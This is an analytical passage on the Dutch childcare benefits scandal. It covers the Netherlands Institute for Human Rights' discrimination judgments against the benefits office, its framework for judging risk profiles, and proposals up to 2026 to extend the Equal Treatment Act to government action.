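The legal scholar Jan-Peter Loof writes that it is not easy to say whether the scandal involved direct discrimination, but he points out that the Data Protection Authority did identify one case, on the ground of nationality. The Institute's first six judgments do not contradict that finding, because they concerned what had happened to particular parents. A parent without Dutch nationality would have had a stronger claim if the risk classification model had selected them while it was using the nationality indicator.

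*A Colonial Echo* (Vos, 2025), an opinion column in the *Curaçao Chronicle*, reports that on 3 July 2025 the Institute found for the first time that the benefits office had made a direct distinction based on race and origin. If so, the state can no longer say that the Institute has rejected direct distinction in every case. Vos also calls the treatment deliberate and describes it as a racist state practice. A finding of direct distinction alone does not establish either claim, because it does not require intent and concerns only the people who complained.

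More recent research appears to reach the opposite conclusion. In December 2026 State Secretary Eerenberg told parliament that a study of 1,400 benefits office files had found no discrimination against families with a Turkish or Moroccan background, as van Arendonk reported in *Onderzoek* (2026). However, these families faced additional checks more often, and the cause is not fully known.

This does not refute the Institute's findings of indirect distinction, because under the reversed burden of proof an unexplained difference counts against the office. The study's conclusion is easier to reconcile with the judgments if it means officials did not treat these families differently because of their background.

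### Whether the state should contest each complaint

Heite asked why the state kept defending itself after losing six times. The parents had already suffered a great deal, and further litigation could damage trust in the government. Heite also asked whether the state would acknowledge discrimination immediately in future cases.

The state secretary refused to do so across the board. She said that the office contested claims of direct distinction because it believed there had been none, and that the Institute had agreed in every case so far. The office no longer defended itself against claims of indirect distinction if a file showed a presumption that it could not rebut by justifying its methods. She added that the office did not know who had complained, or about what, until the Institute forwarded a complaint, and that each complainant was entitled to an individual judgment. She also accepted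 that parents' experience is the same whether the discrimination was direct or indirect, and that the procedure can be very hard on them.

The state has the better argument on direct distinction. Whether an official treated a particular parent differently because of origin has to be determined from that parent's file, and a blanket admission would be untrue in some cases. The state's argument is weaker on indirect distinction. The office cannot concede before a complaint arrives, because it does not know who has complained, but it can concede as soon as one does, as Judgment 2024-80 shows.

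Speed is another reason to concede early. By September 2023 about 72 people had come to the Institute, and it published six judgments over roughly the next year. At that rate it would need about twelve years to handle them all, although uncontested cases should take less time. Van Dijk and colleagues list the complexity of the benefits cases among the causes of the Institute's wider backlog, along with the pandemic and staff shortages. The Institute completed 78% of its judgments within six months in 2017 but only 9% in 2022, and it has since extended its target to nine months.

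### What a judgment adds to compensation

In the exchange between Heite and Achahbar, the state secretary denied suggestions in some press coverage that parents needed a finding from the Institute before the state would take discrimination into account in their compensation. UHT looks for signs of unequal treatment in every victim's file, and its compensation scheme for biased treatment also covers alleged discrimination. Parents who suspect discrimination that their file does not show can go to the Institute.

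A judgment from the Institute can still help a parent qualify for the scheme for biased treatment. According to the 2023 briefing note from the Ministerie van Financiën, parents whose benefit the office had reclaimed or set to zero could use the scheme if the Institute or the office itself concluded that discrimination was part of the cause. They might then also qualify for additional damages.

This is most useful to someone whom UHT has not yet compensated. Most people who complained to the Institute had already received compensation, so the state decides case by case whether to pay them more. It offers to cover the costs of the procedure, including legal help, travel and lost working time. UHT also offers each complainant a personal meeting after the judgment, whatever the outcome.

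Parents can seek damages in the civil courts, and the Institute can bring a case there too. The court must take the Institute's judgment into account but makes its own decision on whether the state acted unlawfully and what it owes. The claim need not involve discrimination. In November 2026 a court in The Hague held in an interim judgment that the state had acted unlawfully towards the children of a mother caught up in the scandal, as van Arendonk reported in *Rechter oordeelt* (2026). The court reasoned that the state could have foreseen that years of repayment demands would harm the children.

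### Criticism of the Institute as a judge

A week after the Institute published its 2022 study, the columnist Verburgt (2022) argued in *Dit College moet ophouden voor rechter te spelen* that the Institute should stop judging complaints altogether once it had finished with the benefits cases. Verburgt objected that the procedure looks like a trial but ends in a judgment that nobody can enforce or appeal. The Institute publishes the name of the accused party, whose reputation may suffer. Parents go through a stressful procedure, but the Institute can neither award them money nor return children taken into care. Verburgt also thought that members could not look neutral as judges while also campaigning on human rights.

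The objection that the Institute's judgments are not binding is weakest in the case of the benefits office. In its response to the parliamentary inquiry, the cabinet promised that the office would follow the Institute's judgments on individual complaints, and it repeated the promise in November 2022. Verburgt acknowledged this. A later cabinet could abandon this political commitment, but the office's concession in judgment 2024-80 suggests that the promise has changed how the office responds to complaints.

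Other organisations usually act on the Institute's judgments as well. Van Dijk and colleagues found that those judged to have discriminated took some measure in 73% to 88% of cases each year from 2017 to 2022. According to the interior minister's response to the evaluation, *Reactie op evaluaties College voor de Rechten van de Mens* (Rijkaart, 2025), the Institute puts the figure at over 80% and sees no need for binding powers. The average of the six yearly percentages is slightly lower, about 79%. A measure can be anything from an apology or staff training to damages, so these figures do not show that four in five complainants got what they wanted.

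The evaluation describes the Institute's judging as careful and expert, but it covers the years up to 2022. The Institute gave its first judgments on the benefits office in October 2023, so the evaluation is good evidence about the Institute's general procedure but not about its reasoning in these cases.

Verburgt's criticism of the members' double role was stronger. The Institute had long chosen not to separate its judging fully from its policy work, because individual complaints often reveal wider problems. In 2025 it adopted rules that distinguish more sharply between members who judge and members who do research and give advice. The double role was a bigger problem in the benefits complaints, because the Institute judged the cases using its own study as the main statistical evidence, and the office could dispute that study only before the Institute.

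Geel did not have the double role. The law requires the chair to be qualified to serve as a judge unless exempted, and Geel had an exemption. According to Verburgt, every member except the chair took turns judging complaints. Other members therefore made the judgments, and by the month of the first ones, an interim chair was writing to ministers on the Institute's behalf.

The lack of an appeal remains a weakness, though a limited one. An organisation that disagrees with one of the Institute's judgments cannot have it overturned, but it does not have to comply, and if the complainant sues, a civil court will examine the matter afresh. The benefits office gave up part of this protection when the cabinet promised to follow the judgments.

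## What Geel and the Institute asked the government to change

The Institute could judge whether the benefits office had discriminated against parents, but only years after the office had taken their money. To prevent a repeat, Geel and the Institute also asked the government to train its officials, examine how it selects people for checks, and let citizens complain to the Institute about far more of what the government does.

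### Prejudice and training

In her foreword to *Jaarverslag 2021*, the Institute's annual report for 2021, Geel presented prejudice as the root of the problem. She wrote that the scandal had made it more than clear how deep prejudice runs in Dutch society, and that both government and citizens had to learn to recognise it in behaviour and policy. The report appeared in May 2022, four months before the Institute published its figures. Geel mentioned the dozens of parents who had asked for a judgment, but she didn't ask for any particular form of redress for them. The cabinet was already running the compensation schemes, and it now aims to finish compensating all parents financially by the end of 2027.

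Geel supported raising awareness as the remedy. The cabinet had commissioned the Institute to develop a programme for the agencies that carry out government policy. The Institute planned the programme, *Vooroordelen Voorbij* ("Beyond Prejudice"), for 2022 to 2024 and combined research, training and public information in it. The government therefore adopted this request in full, and the idea had been as much the cabinet's as the Institute's.

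It is unclear whether the training changed how officials treat people. *Risicoprofilering* (2024), a later briefing note by the Institute for members of parliament, cited research by the WODC, the justice ministry's research centre, which had found only a few methods shown to prevent ethnic profiling in Dutch police checks. Street checks differ from work on benefit files, but the finding gives little reason for confidence in the training.

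Training also can't correct selections that officials don't make themselves. HOTHOR and the risk classification model would have selected the same files for an unprejudiced official.

### The 2021 framework for risk profiles

The Institute had already addressed selection rules in *Discriminatie door risicoprofielen* (2021), a framework for judging whether a risk profile discriminates by race or nationality. It defines a risk profile as one or more criteria that an agency uses to estimate the risk of a violation and decide whom to check, so a single crude rule counts as well as an algorithm. The framework describes the legal minimum, and the government may set stricter rules.

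An agency first asks whether the risk profile treats people differently from others in a comparable situation. It almost always does, because risk profiles are meant to distinguish between people.

The agency then has to establish whether the difference is related to race or nationality. This is clear for some criteria. Selecting people born abroad legally counts as a distinction by race. Selecting people with a foreign or second nationality is a distinction by nationality, and can also be an indirect distinction by race. For neutral-looking criteria such as postcode, income or low literacy, the agency has to compare the people it selected with everyone it could have selected. If one group is overrepresented, the profile makes an indirect distinction.

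The next question is whether any justification is possible. The framework rules it out in three situations:

- The profile makes a direct distinction by race in social protection, which includes benefits. The Equal Treatment Act lists the only permitted exceptions, and none of them fits a fraud check. The Institute applies this ban even if origin was only one factor among several.
- Race or ethnicity is the only or the decisive criterion, in any area of government.
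- The profile targets one particular origin or nationality.

In all other cases the agency can try to justify the profile. It needs a legitimate aim, and courts accept fighting fraud as one. Together, the criteria must be relevant and objective enough to help achieve that aim, and the agency must be able to explain why it selected one person and not another. If it uses race or nationality, it must also prove that no reasonable alternative exists and that the benefit outweighs the harm. Only "very weighty reasons" are enough, though courts give the state somewhat more room in social security, immigration and national security.

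The state may apply different rules to foreigners who want to enter the country, and it may ask about nationality when a benefit requires a sufficiently close tie to the Netherlands. These uses do not justify treating foreign nationality as a sign of fraud.

Two welfare cases in the framework show how courts have ruled on selecting claimants for checks by birthplace. In 2004 the city of Haarlem reinvestigated all 84 of its welfare claimants who were born in Somalia. Both the Institute's predecessor and a district court found this discriminatory. Utrecht looked for undeclared property abroad among claimants who were born outside the Netherlands and had spent more than 28 days abroad at least once in recent years. This group included 950 people from many countries, and the city drew a random sample of 200 from it. The highest court for social security cases allowed this, partly because birthplace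 is relevant to where someone might own property and partly because Utrecht had not targeted one country.

The Utrecht case also exposes a difficulty with the framework, because an agency could get different answers about the same profile from the Institute and from the court. Under the Institute's reading of the Equal Treatment Act, the profile should have failed, since birthplace abroad counts as race and welfare counts as social protection. The framework explains that the court instead applied the European Convention on Human Rights, which leaves more room.

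### Applying the framework to two selection rules

If treated as a distinction by nationality, the nationality indicator in the risk classification model would not fall under the automatic bans, because it was one of several indicators and did not single out one foreign nationality. It would still fail the necessity test, because the office could have used residence data instead, as the Data Protection Authority had pointed out.

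In its 2024 note, the Institute argued that a nationality criterion is really a distinction by race unless citizenship itself is relevant to the check. If that made the indicator a direct distinction by race, the office could not have justified it at all.

HOTHOR is a less clear case. Under the framework, the size of income-related benefits is a neutral-looking criterion that can make an indirect distinction if people of non-Western origin have lower incomes and so receive more. The 2022 study found that HOTHOR selected parents of foreign origin considerably more often, so the rule needs a justification.

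The office has a reasonable argument, because an error in a large award costs more for both the state and the parent who has to repay it. But a large award is not necessarily more likely to be wrong. The office would have to show how often HOTHOR's checks found errors compared with a random sample, and why a less burdensome check would not have found them. Good figures might justify HOTHOR, but it is hard to imagine any that would justify the nationality indicator.

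The cabinet adopted the framework as guidance within weeks. In its reply of 14 December 2021 (Ministerie van Binnenlandse Zaken en Koninkrijksrelaties, *Brief van de minister van Binnenlandse Zaken en Koninkrijksrelaties*, 2021), it promised to distribute the framework across the civil service and use it to review existing risk profiles. It refused the total ban on origin-related criteria that the House of Representatives had pressed for. This did not go against the Institute's advice, because the framework had not proposed such a ban. But a footnote in the reply allowed extra checks on particular nationalities at particular times and places "within the applicable legal frameworks", which is hard to reconcile with the rule against targeting a single nationality.

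### What Geel told the Senate

On 14 February 2022 Geel and the Institute's vice-chair, Jan-Peter Loof, spoke to a Senate inquiry into why discrimination persists despite the laws against it. The Eerste Kamer's *Verslag van een openbaar gesprek* (2022) is the transcript.

Geel told the senators that people who discriminate maliciously are by far the smallest group. More often she saw unawareness, ignorance and sometimes indifference. One senator took this to mean that there was no structural discrimination, only unfamiliarity and clumsiness. Geel disagreed, using the police as her example. She said that something in the culture and mechanisms of the work made it "not entirely innocent", even if hardly anyone discriminated on purpose.

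She mainly asked for oversight of how a government scheme works in practice as well as on paper. She also wanted to consider complaints together, because fifty similar ones can point to a problem that nobody can prove in a single case. This approach fits the benefits scandal better than her foreword's emphasis on prejudice, since a rule like HOTHOR looks harmless until someone counts the people it selects. But she was too generous to the benefits office when she said it was often very complicated to say on paper that its actions had been wrong from the outset, because the unlawful nationality indicator was part of the model's design.

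The government has partly adopted the idea of oversight. In its 2021 reply, the cabinet described several discrimination checks, but mostly for laws, policies and algorithms still being designed. According to its progress letter of 2 July 2026, the interior ministry has been studying how to give all government bodies access to a "selectivity scan" developed by the government's economic forecasting agency, as part of an effort to detect unequal treatment by algorithms. The minister has promised parliament an update in early 2027.

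Geel did not ask for binding powers. She argued that a binding judgment would quickly turn the procedure into a legal fight, when it should also make organisations aware of what they are doing. She was cautious about extending the Equal Treatment Act, but she could imagine lawmakers reconsidering its limits and wondered whether the coming evaluation of the Institute should consider this.

### What Loof told the Senate

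Loof argued for extension in more detail. He pointed out that administrative courts see only one person's case at a time, and the country's highest administrative court had admitted how hard this makes it to spot a pattern.

He thought there were good arguments for letting the Institute judge more government action. But he warned that a careless extension could let it judge almost every decision on care and social support, because those decisions nearly always concern someone with an illness or disability.

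Loof also suggested that lawmakers consider making evidence from discriminatory checks legally irrelevant. An agency that could not use what it found would have a strong reason to choose carefully whom it checks. This would have been a drastic change for the benefits office. The government's 2026 plan for the Equal Treatment Act does not include it.

He saw little room to make discrimination easier to prove. In a recent case before the Institute, a bicycle repairer had bluntly refused a dark-skinned woman a loan bike. The Institute found enough facts for a presumption of discrimination, but only after some debate, because it did not want to treat a complainant's impression as a fact.

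### The Institute's advice in 2024

By the time of a House of Representatives round table on 23 May 2024, the Institute had become stricter about race. A court of appeal in The Hague had ruled in February 2023 that the border police could not use ethnicity when selecting travellers for immigration checks, overturning a 2021 judgment that had allowed it. In its note for the round table, the Institute pointed out that other courts might not follow this ruling. It argued that this would make little practical difference, because the European tests are so strict that using race in a risk profile can almost never be justified.

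The Institute recommended that enforcement agencies adopt a clear norm forbidding profiling by origin-related characteristics, and include it in their internal rules and training. It also recommended that an agency with doubts about a profile be required to submit it to an outside body for a binding human rights test before using it. Finally, it recommended that the government invest in training and in research on what works.

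The norm goes further than the cabinet's 2021 position, which allowed exceptions. The Institute's recommendation was not quite absolute either, because the outside test was meant partly for agencies that believed they had an urgent case for an exception. That test is the most important of the three proposals, because the benefits office had wrongly denied selecting by nationality.

The government has only partly adopted the idea. It has a "discrimination test" that public bodies use to examine their own policies and procedures, and the interior ministry has arranged for a project team to support them for four years. The eventual goal is for as many organisations as possible to run the test themselves. The test is neither external nor binding, though it may well uncover problems.

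### The gap in the Equal Treatment Act

The Equal Treatment Act mostly governs employers, shops, schools and other providers of goods and services. It also covers the state when it acts in one of these roles, for example as an employer. It does not cover most "unilateral government action", such as levying taxes, granting permits or stopping people in the street. The main exception is racial discrimination in social protection.

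Groenendijk and Kruyt trace the gap to 1993 in *Algemene wet gelijke behandeling ook van toepassing op handelen van de overheid*. That year, a member of parliament proposed applying the equal treatment bill to everything the government does. The interior minister, Ien Dales, agreed with the principle but considered the amendment unnecessary because Article 1 of the constitution already forbids the state to discriminate. The member then withdrew it. Lawmakers added the exception for race in 2004 to comply with an EU directive.

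In 2008 the cabinet again rejected a full extension. It argued that existing law was sufficient and that the act left no room to weigh the general interest, which the government has to serve. Groenendijk and Kruyt answered that existing law had proved insufficient in the benefits scandal, since the constitution had neither prevented the discrimination nor helped victims prove it. They also calculated that more than 85 of the 500 cases the Institute handled in 2020 concerned government action it had no power to judge.

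On 20 March 2023 the Institute and two other bodies asked the cabinet to bring unilateral government action under both the Equal Treatment Act and the separate act on disability and chronic illness. The other two were the National Coordinator against Discrimination and Racism and the State Commission against Discrimination and Racism, a temporary body that was examining the whole government. The Senate inquiry had recommended extending the Equal Treatment Act in this way in June 2022, and a House inquiry made the same recommendation in February 2024.

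### The minister's answer

Interior minister Heerma answered the three bodies' request on 27 March 2026, three years after they made it, in *Brief van de minister van Binnenlandse Zaken en Koninkrijksrelaties* (2026). He agreed to extend the Equal Treatment Act to all unilateral government action and to every ground in the act, including religion, sex and nationality. But he left the disability act for further study, in line with Loof's warning.

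Heerma gave an example from the tax authority, where the Institute can judge a complaint of racial discrimination against the benefits office but not a similar complaint against the department that levies taxes. He added that the Institute's procedure is free and accessible, and that the Institute specialises in equal treatment law and can examine the steps that led to a decision. The extension would also bring Dutch law into line with a 2024 EU directive on equality bodies.

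He estimated the cost at €3.5 million a year, mainly to handle the additional complaints that the Institute and local anti-discrimination services would receive. The Institute was already struggling to deliver its judgments on time.

For government action, Heerma wants the extended act to replace the current fixed list of exceptions with an "open system", in which the state could defend even a direct distinction by showing that it is objectively justified. He argues that the government makes too many kinds of decisions, for too many public purposes, to list every exception in advance, and that the test would remain strict.

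Groenendijk and Kruyt had proposed a stricter rule. Officials could distinguish on a protected ground only if a statute or a rule based on one expressly allowed it, and an internal instruction would not be enough. They feared that "the general interest" was so vague that the ban could end up having little effect. The benefits scandal supports their concern. The nationality indicator would have failed their test immediately, whereas under an open system the office could at least have argued that it needed the indicator to fight fraud.

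An open system might even weaken the protection parents already have. At present, the law allows no justification for a direct distinction by race in a fraud check on benefits. Heerma's letter leaves unclear whether that rule would survive, although the EU directive behind the rule limits how far lawmakers can relax it.

No bill has reached parliament yet. In March 2026 Heerma hoped to have a draft ready for public consultation after the summer, but by July he expected it in the first half of 2027.

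### The State Commission's reports of 2026

In its last two reports, the State Commission went further than the Institute. It published *Principes voor profilering* (2026), about the government's use of data-driven profiling, on 7 May and its final report on 8 June. According to the news agency ANP in Hart van Nederland's *Rapport* (2026), the commission concluded that discrimination within the government was still widespread and that the government had not done enough with earlier recommendations. The commission called on the government to stop profiling citizens, introduce discrimination tests throughout the public sector and renew discrimination law. The Institute, by contrast, had accepted in 2021 that agencies often need risk profiles because they cannot check everyone.

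Two days after the final report, *Motie van het lid Beckerman* (Beckerman, 2026) asked the government to carry out the commission's recommendations on profiling. Heerma wrote in July that he was preparing a cabinet response to both reports but could not yet say when it would come.

Mirko Noordegraaf, the commission's former vice-chair, told senators on 29 September that public bodies do change their policies and procedures after taking the discrimination test, according to the Eerste Kamer's *Gesprek over tegengaan discriminatie en racisme* (2026). He also thought the test should be more obligatory, which would bring it closer to what the Institute asked for in 2024.
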